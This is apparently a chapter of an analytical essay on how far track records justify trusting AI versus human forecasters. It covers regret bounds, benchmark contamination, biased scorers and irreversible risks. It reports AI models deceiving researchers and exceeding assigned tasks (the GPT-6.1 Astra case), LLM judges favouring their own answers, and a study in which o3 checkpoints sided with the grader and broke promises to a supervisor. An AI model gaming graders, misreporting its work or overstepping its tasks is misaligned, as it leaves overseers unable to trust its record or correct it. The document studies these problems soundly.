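To see what this costs, suppose that n rounds divide equally into G classes and that the agency knows these numbers in advance. Each class has n/G rounds, so for m methods, the guarantee limits the total regret within one class to √((n/G)·ln m / 2). Adding up the G classes gives √(G·n·ln m / 2), and dividing by n gives:

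average regret ≤ √(G·ln m / 2n)

For two methods and 1,000 rounds, the limits are:

| Number of classes | Rounds in each | Limit on average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.059 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.13 |

Equal classes are the worst case, so the limit is lower if most rounds fall into a few classes.

Whether splitting is worthwhile depends on how much the best method varies between classes. In the example with shared questions, the AI makes 105 mistakes and the human 135. Using the AI for routine questions and the human for novel ones would bring this down to 90. An agency that chooses between them at random, in proportion to their weights, has these limits on its expected number of mistakes:

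- With one set of weights, the limit is 105 + 19, or 124.
- With separate weights for routine and novel questions, it is 90 + 24, or 114.
- With fifty equal classes that add nothing to the distinction between routine and novel, it is 90 + 132, or 222.

The right split improves the guarantee, but a very fine one makes it useless, because even following the human on every question would lead to only 135 mistakes.

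The agency should also choose its classes before looking at the results. If it tries enough ways of dividing up the past, such as by month, wind direction or day of the week, it will probably find some class that contains the present week and in which its preferred forecaster is ahead.

### Predictors that specialize

The agency doesn't have to choose between broad and narrow classes. Freund, Schapire and colleagues, in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, extend exponential weighting to *specialists*, predictors that may abstain. A specialist is "awake" in rounds when it makes a prediction and "asleep" in the others. With the logarithmic loss, each round works like this:

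1. Average the predictions of the specialists that are awake, using their current weights.
2. When the outcome is known, multiply the weight of each awake specialist by the probability it gave to that outcome, divided by the probability that the average gave to it.
3. Leave the weights of the sleeping specialists unchanged.

Because of the division in step 2, a specialist gains weight only when it does better than the combined forecast in the same round. If every awake specialist gives 95% to what happens, no weights change. A specialist that makes predictions only in easy weeks therefore can't build up a misleading lead like the AI's in the table above.

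In their guarantee, Freund and colleagues compare the agency with the best fixed mixture of specialists, in which those who are awake share the influence in each round. They can't compare it with the best single specialist, since that specialist may have been asleep most of the time. The guarantee holds even if an adversary decides who is awake.

Suppose the agency has fifty classes of weeks. It sets up one specialist for each forecaster in each class, and also keeps both forecasters as predictors that are always awake, which makes 102 in all. If they start with equal weights, the theorem gives these limits on total regret under the logarithmic loss:

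| Standard of comparison | Separate weights for each class | 102 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecaster overall | 34.7 | 4.6 |
| Better forecaster in each class | 34.7 | 35.6 |

The agency accepts a slightly weaker guarantee relative to the best choice in each class and gets a much stronger one relative to the better forecaster overall. If the classes turn out to be irrelevant, it has lost little by including them.

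The classes can also overlap, so the agency can have specialists for rain and for snow. Freund and colleagues give the example of sorting news articles into categories such as politics and sports, with a specialist for each word that makes a prediction only when the word appears. There may be around 100,000 such specialists, but only a few make predictions for each article.

Periods of time can be classes too. One specialist might follow the AI from week 1 to week 50, and another might follow the human from week 51 to week 100. With a specialist for every combination of forecaster and period, the agency can do nearly as well as someone who switched at the best moments, without knowing in advance how many switches there will be or how long the game will last. There are infinitely many of these specialists, but the calculation needs only one running weight for each forecaster.

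This only partly solves the reference class problem. Someone still has to draw up the list of specialists, and the agency has to recognize which class a week belongs to before it sees the outcome. If a landslide has changed the river and nobody has noticed, no specialist in changed rivers will make a forecast. And if heavy rain and snow have coincided only once, a specialist in that combination will have almost no record, so the method has to rely mostly on weights based on other specialists' records in different conditions.

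### Whether facts about the subject matter more than records

Norton's view that facts about the subject make an inductive inference good gives a different answer to which cases are relevant. *The Material Theory of Induction* develops this view through Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. Curie had only a few tiny samples, because several tons of ore residue yielded a few tenths of a gram of radium. Yet she and other chemists were confident that radium chloride in general forms crystals like those of barium chloride.

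The rule "some As are B, so all As are B" can't explain their confidence. Every sample Curie had fitted the generalizations "all radium chloride is in Paris" and "Curie prepared all radium chloride" as well as it fitted the one about crystals. She couldn't have chosen among them by counting samples.

According to Norton, a fact about chemistry justified the inference. Over the previous century, mineralogists had learned that each crystalline substance generally has a single characteristic form, if forms are classified by crystal system rather than by exact shape. Table salt, for example, usually forms cubes but can form octahedra if urea is present, and both shapes belong to the same system. The inference was still risky because some substances have more than one form, such as carbon, which occurs as both graphite and diamond.

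Norton concludes that "all induction is local" and that people reduce the risk of an inference by learning more about its subject. In *Author's responses*, a later reply to critics, Norton (2021) accepts that Curie's generalization probably covered only samples "prepared under comparable conditions". Temperature, impurities and the rate of evaporation could affect the crystals, so chemistry also determines what counts as comparable.

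The agency can use the same approach. A hydrologist may know that heavy rain melts snow, so the two together put more water into the river than either does alone. In that case neither the twenty rainy weeks nor the twelve snowy ones are a good guide to a week with both, and the agency could not have learned this from any calculation based on the AI's past losses.

Schurz and Thorn (2020), in *The material theory of object-induction and the universal optimality of meta-induction*, try to combine Norton's account with meta-induction. They argue that Norton's account leads to a circle or a regress, because each fact that justifies an inference needs its own justification, and that meta-induction can solve this problem. Norton's account, in turn, supplies the subject-specific details that meta-induction leaves out.

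Norton denies that this regress arises, because it requires each fact to depend on a more general one and he finds no such hierarchy in science. In his view, well-established claims support each other in a network, which may contain circles but leaves none of its claims unsupported. This account describes how scientists justify particular claims, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who shares Hume's doubt about the whole network.

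Bakshi thinks Schurz's and Norton's views conflict, since Curie had facts but no track record. Bakshi calls Norton's theory "memoryless", meaning that past success plays no part in whether an inference is good. The two views also differ about the role of people. Schurz defends the assumption of a finite pool of methods because human minds are limited, whereas on Norton's view an inference can be good even if nobody exists to make it.

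The contrast is too sharp, at least for the agency's purposes. Norton allows that a method's reliability can be the fact that justifies accepting its results. A track record is evidence of that reliability, provided the coming cases resemble the recorded ones in the ways that matter. The agency therefore needs hydrology to decide which weeks are comparable, and the record to find out which forecaster did better in them. It can do both without settling whether meta-induction solves Hume's problem of induction.

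### Benchmarks and the questions people actually ask

Developers usually measure AI models with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Anyone who uses the scores to decide whether to trust a model treats the benchmark as a reference class for their own questions. This can go wrong in several ways.

One is *contamination*, which happens when a model has already met the benchmark's questions in its training data. If a share s of the questions were in the training data and the model answers all of those correctly, and a is its success rate on new questions, then:

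score = s + (1 − s)·a

Suppose 30% of the questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets all of those right and half of the others. Its score is 65%. A human who had seen none of the questions and got 60% right would appear worse, but on new questions the human would score 60% and the model 50%. Giving both the same questions doesn't solve this, because a question can be new to one and familiar to the other. Future events can't have been in the training data, so the model's success on familiar questions isn't evidence of how well it will forecast them.

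Contamination from training data also limits the use of past events as tests. Schurz allows such tests only if a method's designers didn't use those events, and it is hard to find events that meet this condition for a model trained on much of the internet. If news reports about the agency's hundred weeks were in the training data, a model that appears to forecast those floods may only be reproducing those reports. Forecasts that the model made before each outcome don't have this problem.

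An accurate track record can also mislead if whoever publishes it selects the most favorable results. Suppose an AI and a human are each right 70% of the time on every kind of question. A developer tests them on twenty sets of 100 questions and publishes only the set on which the AI scored highest. If their errors are independent, the AI will lead on that set by an average of about 8 percentage points, purely by chance.

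Benchmarks also tend to contain questions that are easy to score, so they leave out many tasks people want help with. Performance on short questions with one right answer is a poor guide to performance on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it will finish a 100-step task correctly only 37% of the time. At 98% per step, this falls to 13%. Models may do better than this by noticing and correcting their mistakes, but a benchmark of single steps doesn't measure that ability.

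Finally, conditions may change after the test. The agency's AI might have built its record on readings from ten river gauges, three of which have since broken. As Norton recommends for crystals, the agency should find out what the forecasts depend on and then check whether any of it has changed.

### Whether a record carries over to a new model

A developer may also replace the model itself. The new version usually has a similar name and comes from the same company, so it is natural to credit it with its predecessor's record.

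A case from September 2026 shows the risk. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the new model to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI then confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

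Someone who had judged GPT-6.1 Astra by its predecessor's record would have missed these problems. The case shows that a model can be expected to do better at tasks and still do worse at staying within its instructions, so a record of task performance is weak evidence about whether a model will stay within its instructions. A single case can't show how often new versions are worse, and this one made the news because it was unusual.

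Released models are the ones that passed the company's tests. Their record is therefore a reasonable guide to the next model that passes, but too favourable a guide to the next model the company trains, which might not pass.

In the prediction game, a new version is a new member of the pool, so the agency faces the problem of expanding pools that Sterkenburg raised in *The Metainductive Justification of Induction* (2019). Mathematically, the agency can give the newcomer any starting weight. Suppose that under the logarithmic loss the old model has 96% of the weight and the human has 4%, and the agency transfers half of the old model's weight to the new one. From then on, the agency's total regret is at most 0.73 relative to either model and 3.2 relative to the human. Starting the new model at 1%, as in the earlier example, would raise the limit for that model to 4.6.

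The larger starting weight gives a better guarantee if the new model is good, but it gives an untested model almost half the influence on this week's forecast. If the developer withdraws the old model, the agency can no longer split the weight between the two and has to decide whether to give the new model all of it.

To compare the two models fairly, the agency has to run both on new weeks. The new model probably has more recent training data, which may include the outcomes of the hundred weeks that its predecessor had to forecast. If the new model's loss is 0.1 higher on average, and the weekly difference between the two has a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 16 weeks for the average difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the new model's loss is only 0.05 higher, it takes about 64 weeks. With a month or so between versions,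 as OpenAI had planned, another model would arrive long before the test was over. This is less of a problem for questions with quick answers, because a model can build up a record on thousands of them in a day.

The agency can also run a partial check before the outcomes are known, by giving both models the same yes-or-no questions about the future and counting how often they agree. If they agree on 98% of the questions, their success rates on those questions can differ by at most 2 percentage points, whatever the outcomes. The old record is then good evidence about the new model for questions of that kind. If they agree on only 80%, the new model could be up to 20 points better or worse, and the agency should treat it as a forecaster with little record of its own.

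## Who keeps the score, and what happens when outcomes cannot be checked

A new model can build a record quickly only if someone can tell which of its answers were right. The agency's forecasts are easy to check, since anyone in the valley can see whether the river has flooded. A patient with two conflicting diagnoses usually can't check them, and developers increasingly rely on AI models to check other models' answers.

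### A novice and two experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can justifiably trust one of two experts who disagree. The novice can't settle the disagreement directly, because that would take expertise. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, how other experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the best of these.

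But scoring an expert's past answers also seems to take expertise. Goldman responds by distinguishing *esoteric* statements, whose truth a novice can't determine, from *exoteric* ones, whose truth a novice can. A statement can change from esoteric to exoteric over time. In 2001, only someone with astronomical knowledge could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see whether it happens. Similarly, people who don't know how to repair an air conditioner can tell whether the room is cool again.

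An eclipse is a *checkable outcome*, one that the person choosing between methods can verify without relying on those methods. Someone who repeatedly predicts such outcomes correctly must know something the novice doesn't, especially if there were thousands of possible answers. Goldman adds that experts who have proved themselves this way can vouch for others. But he admits that novices can only occasionally find the records they need. A juror, for example, can't look up how often an expert witness has been right.

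### Weighting experts instead of choosing one

Goldman wrote that track records provide "no algorithm" for resolving every such disagreement. Herrmann (2022), in *Prediction with expert advice applied to the problem of prediction with expert*, proposes exponential weighting and related methods. With these, the novice never has to decide which expert is right. Herrmann acknowledges that this partly answers Goldman's question by changing it. It also works only under certain conditions:

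- The predictions concern a sequence of events, such as inflation in each quarter.
- The novice sees every expert's prediction before making her own. Herrmann suggests that experts register their predictions on a public platform, as people already do on the forecasting site Metaculus.
- The novice learns the outcomes afterwards.

The last condition requires precise questions. In Herrmann's example, experts predict whether a team will win a match. An earthquake stops play with five minutes left and the team far ahead. The team didn't win, but the experts who expected it to win seem to have been closer. Herrmann recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which a question is clear enough if a clairvoyant could score the predictions without asking what it meant. "Will the river flood?" would fail this test, so the agency could instead ask about the water level at a named gauge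 by a named hour.

Herrmann sees an advantage in having to predict observable events. People who disagree about climate change can all forecast the number of storms next season, and their track records don't depend on which cause they give for the storms. But many important claims have no observable consequences for years, and some never have any, such as claims about what would have happened under a policy nobody adopted.

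Whoever picks the questions can also influence the result. Herrmann imagines a policy maker whose favoured experts are good at military and cybersecurity forecasts but bad at environmental ones. The policy maker combines all three topics into one series called "security", so her experts' successes on the first two give them influence over environmental policy.

### Records that a method scores for itself

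Suppose the agency withdraws its staff from the valley and lets the AI fill in the flood log. The AI has no new information, so it logs a flood whenever its own forecast was above 50%. In the opening example, the AI forecast 20% and the human forecast 70%. The log therefore shows no flood, even if the valley flooded, and the squared losses are 0.04 for the AI and 0.49 for the human. The regret guarantee still holds, but only for losses measured against the log, so it ensures that the agency will be good at predicting the AI's log entries, not necessarily floods.

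The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes the general form of this problem. An argument is *epistemically circular* if it defends the reliability of a source of belief using premises that come from that source. For example, someone who checks their eyesight against a chart relies on their eyesight to read the chart. The philosopher William Alston, who introduced the term, argued that we can defend our most basic sources, such as perception, memory and reasoning, only with circular arguments of this kind.

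In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) described his conclusions as mostly optimistic. If perception can give people justified beliefs before they have shown that it is reliable, they can use those beliefs as premises in an argument for its reliability.

The philosophers Jonathan Vogel and Stewart Cohen argued that this makes justification too easy to get. In Vogel's example, which Titelbaum discusses in *Tell Me You Love Me*, Roxanne has never checked whether her car's fuel gauge works. It happens to be reliable. Each day she does the following:

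1. She sees that the gauge reads "full", or whatever it reads that day.
2. She concludes that the tank is full.
3. She compares the two and notes that the gauge was right.

After ten days, the gauge has a perfect record, and she infers that it is reliable. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it, each of her beliefs about the tank is justified, and her conclusion seems justified too. But she has only compared the gauge with itself, so a gauge stuck on "full" would have had the same perfect record.

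Titelbaum calls this a "no-lose" investigation, because it could support the gauge's reliability but could never count against it, and argues that a theory of knowledge shouldn't allow such investigations. Jonathan Weisberg rejects this whole type of reasoning, but *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that his rejection goes too far and that modest restrictions on it are enough to block the gauge argument. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, finds that recent attempts to accept the gauge argument's conclusion don't work.

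Alston also defended our basic sources by arguing that it is practically rational to use them. This was meant to avoid presupposing their reliability, but Lammenranta argues in *Circularity and Stability* that it fails too.

The agency doesn't need to settle this debate. It can't fully escape Alston's circle, since someone has to look at the river and remember what they saw. But relying on eyesight doesn't favour either forecaster, whereas relying on the AI's log favours the AI. Titelbaum's objection suggests a practical test, which is whether the scoring method could have shown that the AI was wrong. The AI's log fails this test because it could not include a flood that the AI had missed, which a person looking at the river could have seen.

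### What biased scoring does to the guarantee

Most scoring is neither perfect nor completely circular. Suppose that every average loss in the agency's records is within ε (epsilon) of the true average loss. This has to hold for the agency's own forecasts as well as for each forecaster's. Let B be the limit on average regret when the scoring is accurate, such as √(ln m / 2n) for m methods and n rounds. Then:

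1. The agency's true average loss is at most its scored average loss plus ε.
2. The guarantee applies to scored losses, so the agency's scored average is at most B above that of any forecaster, including the one who is truly best.
3. The truly best forecaster's scored average is at most ε above its true average.

Adding these up gives:

true average regret ≤ B + 2ε

The condition must cover the agency's own forecasts because a forecaster's scoring errors may cancel out over the whole record but still mislead the agency in the weeks when it relies on that forecaster most. If every score is within ε of the truth, this can't happen, and the result holds without a separate condition on the agency.

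More rounds reduce B but not 2ε. With two forecasters and ε = 0.05, the limit is 0.16 after 100 weeks, 0.12 after 1,000 and 0.10 after 100,000. The agency can come close to this limit. Suppose the scorer records average losses of 0.19 for the AI and 0.20 for the human, but the true averages are 0.24 and 0.15. As the record grows, the agency shifts nearly all the weight to the AI, the worse forecaster, and its true regret approaches about 0.09 a week.

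A scorer's bias does no harm if it is the same for every forecaster. If the scorer takes 0.05 off every loss, the differences between losses don't change, and neither does the regret. The agency should therefore worry less about whether a scorer is lenient than about whether it is more lenient to one forecaster than to the others.

Random errors are also less serious. Suppose the log has a 10% chance of being wrong each week, regardless of the forecasts. If loss is the distance between forecast and outcome, a true loss of 0.1 is recorded as 0.18 on average, and 0.3 as 0.34. The gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.16, but the order stays the same. The limit on expected regret becomes 1.25 times as large but still falls towards zero as the record grows.

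### Late and missing outcomes

The agency may also have accurate scores that arrive late. Suppose each outcome arrives d weeks later than usual. The agency can keep d + 1 separate sets of weights and use them in rotation, so that by the time a set's turn comes round again, the outcome of its last forecast is known. This is the same as splitting the record into d + 1 equal classes, so the limit becomes:

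average regret ≤ √((d + 1)·ln m / 2n)

In the worst case, the agency can't do much better. If the forecasters' errors last for about a year at a time and outcomes arrive a year late, the agency gets only about 19 separate lessons in 1,000 weeks.

Sometimes the agency can check only a few outcomes. If it chooses them at random and changes its weights only after a check, its expected regret over *all* the weeks is at most √(ln m / 2k), where k is the expected number of checks. This is the same limit it would have if it had played only k rounds. The method works because the checked weeks are a fair sample of the rest.

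Feedback is more limited still when the agency sees only the result of the option it chose. For example, it may hire one of two engineers for each repair to a flood barrier and never learn how the other's repair would have held. It can choose at random according to the weights, then divide the loss it sees by the probability of that choice. If it had a 25% chance of hiring an engineer whose repair led to a loss of 0.2, it records a loss of 0.8 for that engineer. When it doesn't hire that engineer, it records 0, so the recorded loss is right on average. The standard upper bound on this method's expected regret is √(2m·ln m / n).

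With two methods and 1,000 rounds, the limits are:

| What the agency sees | Limit on average regret |
|---|---|
| Every outcome, immediately | 0.019 |
| Every outcome, four weeks late | 0.042 |
| Every outcome, a year late | 0.14 |
| About 100 outcomes, chosen at random | 0.059 |
| Only the result of the option it chose | 0.053 |

The last case gets much worse as the pool grows, because the limit depends on m itself as well as its logarithm. With 1,000 methods, the agency would need four million rounds to reach a limit of 0.059, which it would reach in 1,000 rounds if it saw every outcome.

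Herrmann mentions weaker guarantees that apply when some outcomes are missing, and suggests that they might help a policy maker who asks experts what would happen under each of two policies and then adopts only one. But no such guarantee helps if outcomes go missing for reasons connected with the forecasts. Suppose the worst floods sweep away the river gauge, so the agency never learns the outcome in 5% of weeks. Those weeks, when good forecasts matter most, could raise its average regret by up to 0.05.

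### Rewarding predictions about mathematics

Mathematical claims are an extreme case of late scoring, since a proof may arrive decades after the claim, or never. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a betting market:

1. Each day, the algorithm sets a price between 0 and 1 for each claim, which serves as its probability. A share in the claim is worth 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.
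2. *Traders*, which are simple programs, buy and sell shares. One might buy shares in any claim that the sum of two particular odd numbers is even, whenever the price is below 1.
3. A separate search for proofs gradually settles claims, and traders gain or lose accordingly. Each trader has a budget. Until a claim is settled, the algorithm counts the trader's shares at the worst value they could still turn out to have.
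4. The algorithm sets each day's prices so that the traders' combined trades can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth turns out to be.

A trader that has done well can make larger trades and so has more influence on prices, much as a forecaster with a good record gets more weight. There are infinitely many possible traders, so the algorithm adds them gradually and gives later ones less influence.

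Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no trader that runs reasonably fast can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. It follows that if a fast program can list a series of provable claims, their prices approach 1 as the list goes on, even if finding the proofs takes far longer than listing the claims. For digits that no fast program can predict, the price of each possible digit approaches 10%.

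The algorithm therefore shows that a method can learn from records even when outcomes arrive very late. But it is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It also needs a scorer that the traders can't influence, in this case the search for proofs. Herrmann makes a similar point about a novice who can't check two mathematicians' answers on her own, but could if she had a reliable computer to verify them.

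### When AI models judge AI answers

Most questions have no such computer, and checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. If the judge favours its own answers, or those of related models, the record has the kind of unequal bias that more data can't remove.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who had written them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight models did this, including some whose answers ranked among the worst. Because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer, a model can't get this result just by writing better answers. But the comparison measures disagreement with the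 other judges, who may be wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) includes human ratings, and most of the judges it tests favour a related model more than both people and unrelated judges do.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, compared judges' verdicts with the truth on tasks that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. For each judge, they compared how often it passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models. On the coding tasks, eight of the twelve judges were significantly more lenient to themselves, and GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. On a test of following instructions, most of the differences were not statistically significant.

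Even with a ratio of 20, the error in a model's score may be small, because GPT-5's verdicts on the coding tasks were 97% accurate overall. If a model fails 20% of the tests and the judge wrongly passes a tenth of those failures, the model's score is 2 percentage points too high, which could still decide a close comparison.

Other studies question whether the judges really favour themselves. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that stronger models prefer their own answers largely because those answers are better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a model that gets a question wrong is also likely to judge it badly. They therefore compared how often a judge preferred its own wrong answer to a better one with how often it preferred another model's wrong answer. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave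 its own wrong answers an average of 35% of the vote, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. In about half of the earlier experiments they repeated, the remaining self-preference was not statistically significant.

A judge can inflate its own record because it recognizes its own work and favours it, or because it can't recognize its own mistakes. The difference matters for explaining the bias, but less for using the scores, because the record is inflated either way. A model that wrongly classifies a drug as safe will recommend it and then approve the recommendation. This resembles Roxanne's gauge, except that the judge also approves other models' answers when they make the same mistake.

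Being told who wrote an answer can also affect how a judge scores it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then to rate the selections. Since the models wrote no text, they couldn't recognize their own style. With no labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. But labeling a selection as the judge's own, instead of another model's, raised its average score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whoever had made it. In the medical study, however, revealing the models' names slightly reduced self-preference. Hiding authorship is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make a judge impartial.

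A panel of judges from different companies may help more. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Goldman explains that the number of people who agree isn't enough by itself, because a guru's opinion doesn't become more credible when a thousand followers repeat it. Similarly, if AI judges learned the same mistakes from similar training data, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

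This is a particular problem for comparing AI with people, because every judge on the panel is an AI. Ansari and colleagues describe an earlier study in which AI judges tended to prefer AI answers to medical questions to human ones, apparently because of their length and wording. Long answers sometimes scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions.

An agency that uses an AI judge should measure its bias by having people verify a random sample of answers from each side. If the judge misjudges 10% of the answers, verifying 400 from the AI and 400 from the human is enough to estimate the difference in bias with a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

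### Models that learn to please the scorer

So far, the bias has come from the scorer, but the model being scored may also learn to exploit it. Developers train models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a *grader*, usually automated, scores the model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well. A model could learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever the grader rewards, and its record looks the same either way as long as the two coincide.

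Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If both copies follow the grader's supposed preference, the model is *reward-seeking*.

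The researchers applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the longer account of the study, reports that the trend was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two.

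They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of the model | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

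In both cases, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late version's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. It shows that this dependence can occur, but not how common it is.

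Someone who saw only the cases in the last column would record that the late version kept 91% of its promises, which would be a very poor guide to its behaviour in the other cases. The agency's flood forecasts are safer because they are scored against what the river does, so the AI can score well only by forecasting well. When a judge's verdict can differ from the truth, training a model to satisfy the judge may widen the difference, so ε may grow as the model improves.

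Random checks against the truth can limit this, but only if the model can't tell which answers someone will check. Otherwise it might do well on those alone, and they would no longer be a fair sample. The agency can prevent this by waiting until the model has answered and then choosing at random which answers to check. This works only for questions whose answers people can check, which isn't true of every part of alignment research.

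## When one failure is costly or the predictor reacts to being trusted

Even a track record scored without error supports only a claim about average performance, and the regret guarantee assumes that the loss in any single week is limited. The guarantee also compares the forecasters on the weeks as they happened, without accounting for how those weeks might have gone if the agency had relied on a different forecaster.

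### When one week can cost a thousand times as much

So far, no week could cost the agency more than 1. Suppose instead that moving the supplies unnecessarily costs 1, while losing them in a flood costs 1,000. The agency can still use exponential weighting if it divides every loss by 1,000 first and multiplies the resulting limit by 1,000 afterwards. In general, if losses can reach L, then for m methods and a known number of rounds n:

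average regret ≤ L·√(ln m / 2n)

The number of rounds needed to bring this limit down to a given level grows with the square of L. With two forecasters, it takes this long to reach a limit of 1 a week:

| Largest possible loss | Weeks needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3,466 | 66 |
| 1,000 | about 347,000 | about 6,600 |

Dividing the losses by 1,000 protects the agency against a disastrous week mainly by making the weights respond much less to ordinary results. Suppose again that the AI loses 0.1 every week and the human 0.3, and that the agency plans for 100 weeks. By the last week, the AI has 99% of the weight if losses can't exceed 1, but only 50.1% if they can reach 1,000.

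The limit is lower if the agency knows that one of the two forecasters will never cause any loss, even if it doesn't know which. However many weeks there are, its total regret is then at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693, which is still most of the loss from one disaster. If losing the supplies would force the agency to close, it won't have the later weeks that should bring down its average.

### What a record without disasters rules out

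The AI may have gone a hundred weeks without a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is p each week and the weeks are independent, the chance of n weeks without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, the failure rate after n independent trials with no failures could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

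A hundred clean weeks are therefore compatible with a disaster rate of 3% a week. At that rate, the next hundred weeks would have a 95% chance of including at least one disaster. To rule out rates above 1 in 1,000, the agency would need about 3,000 clean weeks, or 57 years.

Disaster-free records also don't show which of two forecasters is safer. Suppose that relying on the AI leads to a disaster in 1 week out of 200, relying on the human leads to one in 1 week out of 2,000, and each disaster adds a loss of 1,000. If their disasters are independent, there is about a 58% chance that neither forecaster has one in the first hundred weeks. In that case the AI will look better, because its ordinary losses are 0.1 a week and the human's are 0.3. But with disasters included, the AI's expected loss is about 5.1 a week, compared with 0.8 for the human.

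### Low stakes and traps

Paul Christiano, who studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, separates these dangers from the problems that continual correction can solve. A setting is *low-stakes* if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes them to notice its errors and retrain it. When new conditions make the system behave badly, they retrain it on the results before it does much damage.

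Christiano's goal for such settings is a total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people intend, on the order of:

ρ·k·√T

T is the number of decisions, ρ (rho) is the largest loss one decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on the results of any of them. For 10,000 decisions that can each cause a loss of at most 1, the shortfall is around 100 if k is 1. If k is 100, the shortfall is around 10,000, which is the largest total loss possible, so this figure rules out nothing.

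Mathematicians haven't proved a regret guarantee of this kind for training large neural networks, although Christiano thinks something similar probably holds there. Developers also need scores that measure what they care about. If people can't understand what a system is doing, things can go badly wrong through many small steps, none of which matters much alone.

Christiano includes all the later consequences of a decision when judging its stakes. A decision that nobody can reverse therefore has high stakes even if nothing bad happens right away. In reinforcement learning, a *trap* is a situation from which a learner can never recover, however well it acts afterwards.

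Suppose two roads lead out of the valley, one of them will collapse under the first truck, and the agency can't tell which. Whatever rule the agency uses, it will choose one of the roads with a probability of at least ½, and that road may be the weak one. So no rule can guarantee better than an even chance of saving the truck. Trying both roads would reveal the weak one, but the agency would lose the truck. It needs evidence from elsewhere, such as an engineer's survey.

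Learning by trial and error works better when mistakes don't have lasting effects. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) cites a proof by Ryabko and Hutter that a learner can eventually do well in environments where it can recover quickly from mistakes.

### When relying on a forecast changes the outcome

The agency's decisions may also affect what it is trying to predict. Suppose the AI gives a 90% chance of a flood, the agency passes on the warning, and the operators of a dam upstream lower the reservoir in time to prevent it. The AI then has a squared loss of 0.81, while a human who said 10% has a loss of 0.01, so the AI scores much worse even though its warning worked.

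Herrmann calls this *act–state dependence*, where the chance of an event depends on what the decision-maker does. A government that uses forecasts of house prices to set housing policy can't ignore this problem, because the policy may change the prices. The problem doesn't arise when a coastal city divides its disaster budget between hurricanes and heatwaves, since the budget doesn't affect the weather.

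As one solution, Herrmann considers asking each expert for a separate forecast for every possible act. The agency could ask for the chance of a flood if the operators leave the reservoir full. But it could score these forecasts only in weeks when the operators did leave the reservoir full, and those would mostly be weeks when nobody expected a flood. The operators could make the sample more representative by leaving the reservoir full in some randomly chosen weeks, but few people downstream would accept the flood risk.

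### Policy regret

Reliance can change the forecasters too. Suppose the AI always loses 0.2 a week, and the human loses 0.1 a week until the agency first relies on the AI. After that, the human stops visiting the river and loses 0.4 a week. An agency that relies on the AI for 1,000 weeks loses 200. The human loses almost 400 over the same weeks, so the agency's regret is zero. But the agency would have lost only 100 if it had relied on the human throughout.

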